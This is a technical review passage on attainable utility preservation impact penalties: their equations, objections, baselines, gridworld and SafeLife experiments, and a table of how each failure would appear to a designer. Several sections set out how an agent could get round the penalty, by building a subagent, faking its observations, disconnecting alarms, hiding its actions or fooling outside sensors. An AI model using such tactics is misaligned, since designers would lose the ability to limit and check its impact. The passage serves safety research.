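The original AUP counted losses because its auxiliary goals represented things other people might want to do. When the agent's own reward is the only auxiliary goal, a loss just means the agent has passed up some chance of earning reward, which cautious behaviour often requires.

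The table gives an invented example with γ = 0.99 and λ = 1. Taking over the second robot is the best action for earning *R*.

| Action | Reward now | V afterwards | Eq. 2 | Eq. 3 | Eq. 4 | Eq. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver a routine box | 1 | 100 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver a one-off box | 1 | 99 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Take over a second robot | 0 | 102 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

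Equation 5 looks like what a designer would want here, since both deliveries are free and the takeover is expensive.

Turner tested this on the off-switch gridworld. The original agent, which used equation 1 and learned values, disabled its switch and finished the level whenever λ was 1 or less. Its only sizeable penalty, about λ against a reward of 1, came from reaching the goal, which ended the level and reduced every auxiliary goal's attainable value to zero. The equation 5 agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. It incurred a penalty for following the best route to the goal but not for finishing the level. Eight steps with a penalty of about λ each would produce this threshold of one eighth.

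The new agent therefore behaved safely over a wider range of weights. But an agent that never moves would also leave its switch alone, so the test can't show whether equation 5 allows an agent to do anything useful.

### Objections to the agent's own reward

Shah's main objection was mathematical. Suppose that the world is deterministic, that *R* depends only on the current state, and that some action is always better than doing nothing. If the agent takes the best action, the denominator of equation 5 is

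V(s) − Q_R(s,∅) = [R(s) + γV(s_a)] − [R(s) + γV(s_∅)] = γ · ( V(s_a) − V(s_∅) )

This is γ times the numerator, so the penalty is always λ/γ, which gives the 1.01 in the table. The penalty would be the same if taking over the second robot had raised the attainable value by 2,000 or by 0.002, as long as it was still the best action. Equation 5 penalizes the agent for acting optimally, regardless of how much power it gains by doing so.

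Shah added up these penalties without discounting them and got an infinite total, so an agent would always prefer doing nothing to following the best plan forever. Discounting them in the same way as the reward gives a finite total of λ/(γ(1−γ)), or about 101λ when γ is 0.99. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, their discounted total is at most 100, so the agent would still do better by doing nothing at λ = 1, but not at a small enough λ.

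Since the denominator caused this result, Shah then tried a constant in its place. He also assumed that doing nothing leaves the state exactly as it was. For an agent whose actions never reduce its attainable value, the penalty for moving from *s* to the next state is then λ times the rise in *V*. Along a whole path most of these terms cancel, because a state's value counts against the agent when it arrives and in its favour one step later, discounted by γ. Apart from a fixed amount that depends on the starting state, the agent ends up maximising the discounted sum of

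R(s) − k · V(s), where k = λ(1−γ)/γ

So the agent's penalty is proportional to how good its state is for its task. A robot standing next to the box it has to deliver would get a larger penalty than one in the far corner of the room, even though neither position affects anybody. Shah thought this looked more like satisficing (settling for a result that is good enough) than like a measure of impact or power.

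He also doubted that the idea behind the equations made sense. Optimising for something over time largely consists of getting into a better position to achieve it, so he didn't see how an agent could do one without the other. Turner replied that a factory manager who has to make plenty of paperclips this month, but will lose the job for increasing production capacity, can still plan ahead and deal with problems. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or switch to a steel with fewer defects. It seems that the instruction is clear only because people already know roughly what "production capacity" covers, and the equations don't contain that knowledge.

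Krakovna objected that the agent's reward is usually a poor approximation of what people want, since otherwise nobody would need an impact measure. Random goals have a reasonable chance of including something that a side effect would spoil. A penalty based on the agent's own reward cannot prevent side effects even in principle, because damage unrelated to the task doesn't change the agent's ability to do it.

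She gave the example of an AI system that designs new viruses in a laboratory. If it accidentally lets one escape, the resulting pandemic might kill almost everyone without making the system any better at designing viruses. Equation 5 would penalise it for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic.

Turner accepted that the approach would do badly on ordinary side effects, including those in SafeLife, the Game of Life worlds he had used to test random goals. He had designed it for a superintelligent agent whose main route to high impact is gaining power over people. Such an agent would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would know that breaking them would get it into trouble. Krakovna was not convinced that power-seeking would be the main danger even for such an agent. Pandemics and accidental nuclear wars don't require anyone to take over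 the world, so a very capable system could cause one without seeking power.

She also suspected that the agent would either do nothing or simply optimise its reward, depending on λ. She proposed testing this in an environment with three possible behaviours: putting a strawberry on a plate, putting it on a plate and also taking over the world, and doing nothing. A good penalty should produce the first behaviour at some value of λ. If the agent only switches between the other two as λ changes, the penalty is useless.

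Turner later said he was sympathetic to the view that using the agent's own reward "isn't quite right in general". He thought there might be a better way to express the idea, and remained slightly more optimistic about it for superintelligent agents than for others.

For a designer worried about side effects, the virus example seems a decisive reason to choose auxiliary goals tied to the agent's surroundings, since no value of λ makes equation 5 penalize the pandemic. An agent could still get around the penalty by building the limiting machine, but it would have to be very capable to do so.

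### Choosing what to compare with

The baseline also raises problems. Lindner and colleagues compare the two main options. An inaction baseline from the start is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never done anything. A stepwise baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing. The AUP formula uses the stepwise baseline.

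A baseline in which the agent has done nothing from the start can make an agent undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In one test, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. In the world where the agent did nothing, the vase breaks. An agent that tries to match that world will lift the vase off, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

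A stepwise baseline prevents this, because by the next step a vase on the floor is already part of the baseline. But it also removes the incentive for useful offsetting. Suppose an agent has to go shopping and leaves the front door open, which will let the wind knock over a vase in the hall. With a stepwise baseline that looks far enough ahead, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards would save the vase but wouldn't remove the penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it.

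Krakovna and colleagues suggested allowing all offsetting but rewarding the agent for every state in which the task is complete, so that it would lose reward by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to protect the finished task might also make the agent ignore the side effects of finishing it. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest instead drawing a causal graph of the task and forbidding the agent from interfering with the consequences of reaching the goal, but not with other effects. The open door isn't one of those consequences, so the agent could close it. Nobody has yet extended this to tasks without a definite goal state.

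Doing nothing may also be dangerous. A car on a motorway that does nothing will probably crash, so a baseline of inaction compares every action with a crash. Turner thought almost any baseline action would work with equation 5, even a random one, provided it didn't systematically help the agent. The car example suggests that the baseline also shouldn't greatly reduce what the agent can achieve. If the baseline is a crash, ordinary steering greatly increases what the car can still achieve, so equation 5 gives it a penalty close to λ.

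Chaotic surroundings cause a similar problem. A robot that crosses a room changes next month's weather slightly, and so would a robot that stayed put. If the measure counts such differences, it penalises every action about equally. A designer who lowers λ until the robot moves may then find the penalty too weak to prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues note that this gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting the detailed consequences of its actions. They favour Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's idea of comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of comparing two particular futures. The robot's walk hardly changes the probability of a storm, even if it changes the date of one. As of 2021, they knew of no working version of this idea.

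Finally, the designer has to decide what the agent imagines itself doing after its action. In Turner's full version of AUP, it imagines doing nothing, so an agent considering a jump over a gap must imagine itself jumping and never preparing to land. Lindner and colleagues would have it imagine following its current policy.

### Subagents

The stepwise baseline has a more serious weakness. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, and Armstrong showed how an agent could exploit this by building a second robot. In his gridworld, a blue button gives the task reward and a red button gives the only auxiliary reward. The agent proceeds as follows:

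1. It assembles the robot from parts lying nearby. At every point its best way of pursuing the auxiliary goal would be to drop everything and walk to the red button, and fitting another part doesn't make that walk longer or shorter. The penalty stays at zero.
2. It programs the robot to wait for two turns and watch. If the agent heads for the red button, the robot will help or hinder it just enough to keep the auxiliary goal's attainable value where it was. Otherwise the robot will pursue the task without restriction.
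3. It switches the robot on. The attainable value still hasn't changed, because it is defined by what would happen if the agent pursued the auxiliary goal.
4. It does nothing from then on, so its penalty remains zero whatever the robot does.

Comparing the two futures after a longer wait isn't enough to fix this. The agent can program the robot to protect the attainable value in the imagined future used for the comparison, and to act freely once the agent's real behaviour differs from the imagined one. This fails if the imagined and real behaviour are the same, for example if the agent does nothing in both, since the robot can't tell them apart.

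The baseline from the start is more robust, but an agent can still get around it by building a second robot. In another of Armstrong's gridworlds, the agent begins eight moves from the red button and pays a penalty if it gets any closer, because its ability to press the button would then exceed the baseline. The penalty-free route to the blue button takes 28 moves, and the direct route takes nine. A second robot can take the direct route, passing right beside the red button, while the agent stays eight moves away and its own ability to press the button doesn't change. This saves time if building the robot takes fewer than 19 turns.

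However, the agent has to give up some control over the robot. If it could order the robot onto the red button as the robot went past, that would count as an increase in the agent's ability. The robot must also stay off the button, because otherwise the agent could attain the auxiliary reward just by waiting. The limit on what the agent is *able* to do has therefore become a much weaker limit on what the robot actually *does*.

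Armstrong's results for different penalties were as follows:

| What the designer penalises | Stepwise baseline | Baseline from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in chosen features of the world | A subagent defeats it | It holds |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | A subagent defeats it | It holds |
| Gains in the agent's abilities | A subagent defeats it | A subagent mostly defeats it |

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* discusses the first row. One such penalty, called "twenty billion questions", compares the expected values of a very large number of variables with what they would have been if the agent had never acted. This baseline doesn't depend on the agent's actions, and the penalty doesn't refer to the agent's abilities. A broken vase counts the same whoever broke it, so the agent gains nothing by building a subagent. But the designer needs a list of variables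 that covers whatever might matter.

The last row is a problem for AUP, which relies on its penalty for gains to limit an agent's power. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so it remains mostly effective with a baseline from the start.

Using the agent's own reward doesn't solve the problem either. Turner had argued that an agent gains nothing from a subagent that restricts its ability to earn *R*. Armstrong replied with a counterexample based on timing, an issue Turner credits the commenter Ofer with noticing first. Suppose the subagent will be ready on turn 10 if the agent works without pausing. The agent programs it so that, if it is ready on turn 10, it spends turn 11 restraining the agent and starts maximising *R* on turn 12. If the agent pauses for one turn, the subagent is ready on turn 11 and also starts maximising *R* on turn 12. Working and pausing then lead to the same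 expected reward, so equation 5 gives a penalty of zero at each stage of construction. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and incurs no further penalty.

Armstrong concluded that the subagent was one example of a more general problem. The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so an agent that can restrict its own later choices can change what the penalty measures. For instance, if it could stop itself from turning while it walks, it could go past the red button without ever being able to press it. Turner broadly agreed. He hoped at first that this was another fixable detail, like earlier objections to AUP, but later thought it somewhat more likely than not that there was no clean solution. He said he hadn't yet thought very hard about it.

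### Other ways round the penalty

*Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several more tactics, all of which apply to the 2018 version of AUP.

The agent might fake its own observations. The utility functions in that version score histories of actions and observations, so whoever controls what the agent observes also controls how well it appears able to achieve a goal. A device could detect which goal the agent is pursuing and show it observations that keep that goal's attainable value unchanged, leaving the agent free to pursue its real goal.

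Armstrong analysed a related case in which the agent's first action can be either to do nothing or to create a powerful subagent, and both lead to exactly the same observations. Swapping the two actions wherever they appear in any utility function produces another utility function with a description of about the same length. AUP's 2018 penalty weights utility functions by the length of their descriptions, so the two actions receive almost the same penalty, even though creating the subagent may transform the world. The argument would fail if the utility functions scored the state of the world instead of histories, but Armstrong noted that this change would turn AUP into something close to the twenty billion questions approach.

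Another tactic is to offset impact in advance by preventing a penalty from arising. Turner proved that an agent cannot cancel a penalty it has already incurred, because the penalty is a sum of absolute values and further actions can only add to it. Suppose a robot's best plan would make people react strongly, perhaps by closing the building, and their reaction would count as impact. The robot could first stop them from reacting, for example by disconnecting the alarm. It might also hide what it had done, which Turner lists as a separate tactic.

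The agent can also delay its impact. The 2018 agent plans within a fixed period called an epoch, and each penalty measures impact only within the limits set by the epoch and a fixed horizon, so a machine on a timer could start up too late to be counted. The penalty also captures less long-term impact as the end of the epoch approaches, which gives the agent a reason to save its most disruptive actions until late. Turner considered a window that moves forward with the agent, but this seemed to make the agent's plans inconsistent over time. He also suggested that designers could commit to switching off any agent that sits idle for a long time and then starts to act, but left open how far they could rely on that.

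### Intent verification

Turner's general answer to these tactics was a rule he called intent verification. He reasoned that an agent with an honest plan takes each action because it helps with the task, whereas a plan to get around the penalty includes at least one action that doesn't. The agent therefore incurs a penalty of 1.01 for any action that, compared with doing nothing, doesn't strictly increase how much of its own goal it can attain within the epoch. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, no plan containing such an action is worth carrying out.

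This works only if actions are small. An action as large as "go to the shop and buy food" could include a trick and still help with the task overall. For large actions, Turner suggested allowing only those that an agent without a penalty would choose, so that the agent follows the best plan until the plan becomes too impactful, then stops. He thought even the first form might be too strict, but he preferred that to one that was too lax.

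Armstrong questioned whether the rule could distinguish honest caution from a trick. An agent that makes one paperclip and stops has to turn down chances to make more, and turning them down doesn't help it make paperclips. If actions are small enough, every plan short of the most extreme one contains steps like this. Turner replied that the rule compares actions with doing nothing, not with the best available action. Making one paperclip is better than making none, so there should be gentle plans in which each step is an improvement. He said the extent to which such plans exist was an open question.

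Shah found that the rule can also make an agent wait until the last possible moment to start its plan. In a predictable world where the agent could carry out the plan at any time before a deadline, starting now is no better than starting later, so the first action doesn't strictly increase what the agent can attain and the rule forbids it. Turner agreed but expected such situations to be rare.

Intent verification would block Armstrong's timing trick, because the trick works by making each step of construction no better than a pause. But intent verification forbids actions that don't improve the agent's prospects, while equation 5 penalizes actions that improve its position for later. Only actions with an immediate benefit, such as the deliveries in the table above, avoid both. An agent under both rules could therefore do little to prepare for a longer task without incurring a penalty.

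### How each failure shows

Most of these failures leave the penalty looking normal or unusually low, so a designer who monitors only the penalty will miss them. The signs below follow from how each failure works, but nobody seems to have tested them systematically.

| Failure | What the designer would see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A machine caps the auxiliary goals | The penalty stays near zero while the task return jumps | Measure attainable values for goals that the agent never trained on |
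| A subagent does the work | The agent does nothing, yet the task return keeps rising | Compare with a run in which the agent was never switched on |
| Faked observations | The agent's readings barely change during large-scale activity | Compare them with sensors the agent cannot reach |
| Offsetting afterwards | The agent reverses the result after collecting its reward | Keep watching after the task is complete |
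| Offsetting in advance | Early actions reduce later penalties but don't help with the task | Remove the penalty and see whether the agent still takes those actions |
| Delayed impact | Disruptive actions cluster near the end of the epoch | Recompute the penalty with a longer horizon |
| Unsafe or chaotic baseline | Routine actions cost as much as destructive ones | Score a set of actions known to be harmless |
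| Agent's own reward as the only goal | As λ falls, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to full optimisation | Look for a λ at which it does the task modestly |

An agent's task return may jump because it has learned a better route, so a jump alone doesn't prove cheating. It is most suspicious when the return exceeds what the agent could plausibly get with the tools it started with. The checks also become less reliable as the agent becomes more capable, because an agent that can build a device to get around its own penalty may also be able to make an outside sensor give false readings. They are most useful early on, in small worlds where the designer can inspect the complete state and see what changed.

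## Learning the attainable values

Once the designer has chosen the auxiliary goals and the baseline, the agent needs estimates of Qᵢ(s,a) and Qᵢ(s,∅) for every goal at every step. It learns them from experience, much as it learns its task.

### The training procedure

1. The designer picks the auxiliary rewards. In a world with a few dozen states, this can mean giving every state a random number between 0 and 1 for each goal.
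2. The agent acts in the world and learns an estimate of Qᵢ for each goal from the auxiliary reward that follows its actions.
3. At each step of the task, the program looks up both estimates for every goal, takes the absolute difference and combines the differences into one penalty.
4. The main policy trains on the task reward minus λ times this penalty, using an ordinary reinforcement learning method.

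With Q-learning, the last three steps can run together, because the agent can learn about a goal without pursuing it. Suppose the box-carrying robot takes a step towards the box and passes the watering can. For the watering goal, that step earns 0.5, and the best estimate from the new square is 60. With γ at 0.996, the step should be worth 0.5 + 0.996 × 60, or about 60.3, so the robot moves its old estimate towards that number. The calculation assumes that the robot will go on to water the plants, even though it is about to pick up the box. The robot can do the same calculation for every other goal, so one walk across the room can update the estimates for all of them.

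Turner and colleagues trained their 2019 agents this way. By default, each step updated 31 tables, one for each of the 30 random goals and one for the penalised task reward. Each agent acted at random 80% of the time for the first 4,000 episodes, which gave it experience of much of the world, and 10% of the time for the last 2,000.

If the auxiliary values are learned at the same time as the main policy, the policy's reward keeps changing. A penalty computed from half-learned values is a poor measure of impact, and the policy may learn behavior from it that it later has to unlearn. The designer can avoid this by learning the auxiliary values first and then freezing them, so that the main policy trains on a fixed reward.

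Freezing the values also freezes their errors. If the estimates miss the effect of spilt paint, the main policy can learn during the rest of training that spilling paint carries no penalty. Continuing to update the values can correct this mistake, but only with experience of spilt paint. A careful agent rarely spills any, so its estimates for paint-covered floors may stay as poor as they were when it stopped exploring.

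### The gridworld experiments of 2019

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small levels, each with one side effect to avoid:

- In *Options*, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- In *Damage*, a person paces across the route, and the agent should not bump into them.
- In *Correction*, the agent should leave its off-switch alone.
- In *Offset*, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back.
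- In *Interference*, it should let a moving pallet reach a person.

They also ran an ablation, which means changing one design choice at a time to see which ones matter.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with Q-learning only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
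| AUP compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Most of these agents searched nine steps ahead in a perfect simulator instead of learning their behaviour. The exceptions were the agent with no penalty and the one that used only Q-learning. The AUP planners took their auxiliary values from the Q-learning agent. The ablation is therefore mainly evidence about how to define the penalty. Only the Q-learning agent tests the whole training procedure, and it passed four of the five levels. It failed Correction because of the one-step comparison described earlier, and no amount of training would have fixed that.

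In the abstract of their paper's first version, posted in February 2019, Turner and colleagues claimed that AUP matched or outperformed relative reachability. This comparison also needs care, because the version of relative reachability they tested counted only losses and compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. AUP agents with either of those features failed levels too. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains. They also noted that Krakovna and colleagues had got it to pass Offset without discounting.

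AUP's clearer advantage was that it required less computation. Relative reachability requires estimating how easily the agent can get from each state to every other, so a world with 1,000 states has about a million pairs to estimate. AUP needs one set of action values per goal, and a designer can keep the list of goals short.

Turner and colleagues also varied the settings of the Q-learning agent. The discount factor, γ, mattered a good deal. With a low γ, attainable values depend mostly on what is close by, so even an ordinary step changes them and incurs a heavy penalty. With γ very close to 1, rewards far in the future count almost fully, and the agent needs much more experience to estimate the values. Performance was best with γ at about 0.996. In the Options level, the agent needed about five auxiliary goals for good results, and it went back to pushing the crate when λ was reduced far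 enough.

An early run of Interference, in which the pallet was a plate of sushi, shows how to find the source of a learning failure. At one penalty weight, the Q-learning agent interfered with the person's meal. Turner was fairly sure that the online learning process caused this, because planning agents with the same weight and the same learned auxiliary values behaved well. The estimates of impact were good enough, but the main policy had not learned to act on them.

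### SafeLife

Tables of values don't scale to worlds with billions of states, such as those of SafeLife, the Game of Life test suite. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which introduced the suite, states that AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli studied this in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agent saw a window of 25 by 25 cells. It could move, do nothing, or create or destroy a neighbouring cell. It earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, while the green patterns already in the level did not affect its reward. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Zero was a perfect score, and disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4.

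A random number for every state would have been hopeless as an auxiliary reward, since the agent would hardly ever see the same state twice. Turner and colleagues generated one differently:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and stored what it saw.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, learned to reduce each observation to a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward.
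3. A second network spent a million steps learning the action values for this reward, and the researchers then froze it.
4. The main policy trained on the penalised reward for another 3.9 million steps, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chose what the number should represent, and nothing in the procedure told the agent that green cells mattered.

The comparison included agents trained without a penalty, using the standard algorithms PPO and DQN, and an agent with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level. The AUP agent was also trained with PPO, so the unpenalised PPO agent is the fairest comparison. The table shows AUP's results relative to that agent.

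| Task | AUP's task reward | AUP's side effects | Simple change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of PPO's | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% of PPO's | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |
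| Remove red patterns | About equal | About 75% of PPO's | Far fewer side effects, less reward than AUP |

AUP did best in the task with random new cells, where the simple penalty failed because the level kept changing whatever the agent did. In the other three tasks, nothing moved unless the agent disturbed it, so counting changed cells measured side effects well. The agent earned less reward with the simple penalty than with AUP because the simple penalty penalized every change equally, including moving a crate that the agent could easily put back.

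AUP only slightly penalizes a move that the agent can quickly undo. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* includes a proof that if the agent can get between two states in at most *k* steps each way, no goal's attainable value can differ between them by more than (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), for rewards between 0 and 1. The SafeLife agents used a γ of 0.97, so moving a crate that takes three steps to put back can change an attainable value by at most about 2.9, compared with a largest possible change of about 33.

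A run with AUP took 8 hours on a graphics processor, only 2 more than PPO alone. On two of the tasks, AUP reached PPO's final level of reward at about the same time as PPO did, despite starting on the task 1.1 million steps later. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have acted as a hint that helped the agent learn, though they could not explain why a random goal would do this.

The results have some weak points. The main comparison combined 18 runs over four sets of eight levels, and the researchers tested the agents on their training levels. They also noted that AUP's performance depended on which levels the generator produced. This may be why, in a separate experiment on the first task with the same settings, the side-effect score fell by only about half, from 4.25 to 2.19, instead of by 72%.

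The benefit shrank further when every episode used a new level. AUP scored 3.93 on side effects, compared with 5.04 for PPO, and its reward fell from 32.1 to 26.1. Compressing observations to 16 numbers instead of one restored the reward to 32.0 and left the side effects almost unchanged, at 3.95. This reduction of about a fifth in side effects is a better guide than the 72% to how a deployed agent would do, since such an agent will keep encountering situations it hasn't trained on.

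A variant that skipped the autoencoder and used a random weighting of the shrunken image cut side effects by 48% in the levels with random new cells, but made no difference when the task was to remove red patterns. Auxiliary goals without designed content can work, but how well depends on whether a network can learn their values.

The strangest result came from adding goals, which had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues tried up to eight in SafeLife.

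| Auxiliary goals | Task reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 29.6 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 3.77 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.27 |

With eight goals the agent earned almost nothing. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who left the cause an open question. The formula averages over the goals, so a longer list should not have made the penalty larger.

### How noise makes an agent passive

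Part of the answer may lie in how noise enters the penalty. (The calculations here use standard properties of the normal distribution and come from no published study.) Suppose an action is harmless, so that the true values of Qᵢ(s,a) and Qᵢ(s,∅) are equal. The two estimates carry independent normal errors, each with a standard deviation of σ. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √2·σ and averages zero. But the penalty takes the absolute value, so errors in either direction count as impact:

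average penalty for a harmless action = √2·σ · √(2/π) = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

The penalty for doing nothing is exactly 0, because the program subtracts Qᵢ(s,∅) from itself and the error cancels. Noise therefore results in a penalty for every other action.

This penalty can be large, because attainable values are large compared with the differences between them. Suppose the earlier robot, with two goals each worth about 100 and λ at 0.67, has estimates accurate to within about 5, so σ = 5. Estimation error then adds about 5.6 per goal to the unscaled penalty for a harmless step, or 11.3 in total. Dividing by the Scale of 200 and multiplying by λ gives a penalty of about 0.038 per step. If delivering the box earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.996, the penalties outweigh the reward for any delivery that takes more than 25 steps. The robot would then do better to stand still, even though nothing on its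 route is fragile.

Noise raises the average penalty less for actions with a large true impact. If the true difference is 3σ, the average penalty is 3.02σ. The gap in average penalty between a harmless action and this harmful one shrinks from 3σ to 1.89σ.

Averaging the penalty over more goals makes it less variable but doesn't lower its mean. With a single goal, the penalty for a harmless action has a mean of 1.13σ and a standard deviation of 0.85σ. With 30 goals whose errors are independent, the standard deviation falls to about 0.16σ, but the mean is still 1.13σ.

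A steadier penalty is also harder to avoid. With one goal, about 11% of harmless actions would have a penalty below 0.2σ, and an agent that can choose among several moves will often find one of them. The agent is again selecting plans whose penalty is underestimated, though here this does no harm. With eight goals and independent errors, only about one harmless action in 100,000 would have a penalty that low. An agent might therefore keep working with one noisy goal but give up with eight equally noisy ones.

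That would fit the collapse in SafeLife, where each goal had its own separately trained value network. The autoencoder output a single number throughout the experiment, so all eight auxiliary rewards were versions of that number. Extra goals could have reduced the noise without measuring anything the first goal missed. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the agent with four goals, which lost most of its reward and still caused nearly as many side effects as PPO.

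A designer can check for this problem by scoring actions known to be harmless. If their average penalty is well above zero and falls as the auxiliary values get more training, estimation error is inflating it. Reducing this error is better than lowering λ, which would also weaken the penalty for real damage.

### Errors shared through one network

When a neural network produces the estimates, their errors are rarely independent, and some of this dependence helps. A network that calculates Qᵢ(s,a) and Qᵢ(s,∅) from the same view of the room will often get both too high or both too low, and subtraction removes the error they share. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average penalty for a harmless action falls from 1.13σ to 0.36σ.

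Turner and colleagues suggested going further by training a network to predict the difference from inaction directly. The network would then learn one small number instead of two large ones, which should leave less room for error. As of 2020 they had not tried it.

Errors that different goals share are more troublesome. Designers often save computation by using one network to process the observation for all the goals, with a small separate output for each. An error in the shared network affects every goal, so thirty goals might measure impact little better than one. If the errors in the differences have a correlation of 0.9 across goals, even infinitely many goals would leave the penalty with 88% of the variation it has with one goal.

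The common part can also leave out relevant information. If it compresses the image of the room so heavily that an intact vase and a broken one look identical, both values come out the same for every goal, and the agent isn't penalized for breaking the vase. Independent noise makes an agent too passive, which its designers will notice, whereas this kind of omission leaves a harmful action unpenalized. Giving the goals separate networks doesn't help if they all depend on the same compressed observation, as they did in SafeLife.

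To find such a blind spot, the designer can take pairs of states that differ in one important respect, such as whether a vase is broken, and check whether the compressed observations differ too. The designer can also compare the penalties from value networks trained on different compressions. If the penalties differ, at least one is wrong, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are right if the networks learned from the same data.

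### Work since 2020

Few researchers have continued with learned attainable values. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, used them in a seven-by-five grid where an agent can reach its goal faster by smashing large water vats. Their agent keeps learning the values of random goals while a neural network learns the task from the same experience. In the simplest level, the agent left 99.5% of vats intact with the penalty and 3.8% without it.

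In another level, a person is trapped inside a vat on the shortest route. The agent with no penalty nearly always freed the person, because smashing the vat was a shortcut. The agent with the penalty freed them in 0.3% of cases. Tong and colleagues raised the rescue rate to 99.8% by adding a reward for improving the same attainable values as seen from the trapped person's position.

They also replaced Q-learning with a rule that keeps the highest value the agent has found for each action so far. This works in a predictable world, because the agent can repeat whatever it managed once. But if outcomes depend partly on chance, a single lucky result would permanently raise the estimate.

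For language-model agents, the method most similar to AUP replaces the learned values altogether. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) identify having to compute auxiliary action values as one of AUP's main limitations. Their penalty is also a sum of absolute differences between a proposed action and a cautious default, but the scores can come from any set of evaluators, such as smaller language models that review the proposal. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the method kept a stronger model's violations close to a rate chosen in advance.

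Such scores are much easier to get than attainable values, but a reviewer that rates a piece of code as suspicious is judging the code itself rather than estimating what the agent could do after running it. The argument that AUP detects gains in power therefore doesn't carry over unless the reviewers look for such gains. The method also only chooses among proposed actions and doesn't train the agent.

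Other recent work does penalise language-model agents for specific kinds of harm. *RLVP* (2026) trains them with penalties for breaking rules that a program can check, such as reading a file before changing it. Violations fell to nearly zero on simulated administration and customer-service tasks, and success rates stayed high. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do favours for one team that can harm an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among favours set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. In both cases somebody had to specify the harm in advance, which AUP was meant to avoid.

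*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them, not when training them. No published study appears to have trained a language-model agent against learned attainable values. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) attributes the limited use of impact measures to their need for observable states, which an agent working on the open internet doesn't have. This is a firm obstacle for measures that compare states directly, but it may be less of one for AUP, since an agent can learn action values from partial observations. Turner and colleagues expected in 2019 that this would let AUP scale to partially observed settings, but a year later the SafeLife study still listed such settings as untested.

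## Setting the weight of the penalty

The penalty weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of impact, so a value of λ means little until somebody defines the units of both.

### Why λ depends on units

Rewards have no natural size. A designer can pay a robot 1 for delivering a box or 10, and a robot with no penalty will behave the same either way. With a penalty, the choice matters:

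10·R − λ · penalty = 10 · ( R − (λ/10) · penalty )

Multiplying the reward by ten therefore cuts the penalty's effective weight to a tenth. In the first vase example, the robot went round the vase because breaking it carried a penalty of about 0.34, while the five-step detour reduced its reward by about 0.05. If the designer set the reward for each box at 20, the delay alone would reduce the robot's reward by about 0.4, and it would walk through the vase.

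The scale of the auxiliary rewards is just as arbitrary. Multiplying them all by ten multiplies every attainable value by ten, and so does the same to the unscaled penalty. If one goal has rewards ten times larger than the rest, it dominates the sum. Attainable values also depend on the discount factor. A goal that gives a reward of at most 1 per step has an attainable value of at most 33 when γ is 0.97 and 250 when γ is 0.996, so a λ tuned at one value of γ may be useless at another.

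*Towards a New Impact Measure* points out that dividing an action into smaller steps can raise its total penalty but never lower it. Suppose a robot's attainable value for some goal falls by 3 as it walks behind a table and rises by 3 as it comes out. The walk has no impact on that goal if it is scored as one action, but an impact of 6 if it is scored as two.

### Dividing by a reference amount

Designers usually deal with this by dividing the penalty by some other quantity in the same units. In 2018 Turner proposed using the impact of making a paperclip. The designers build a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal, and at every step the agent estimates how much impact sending the signal would have. This is the impact unit, and the agent maximises

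score = utility − (total penalty) / (N × impact unit)

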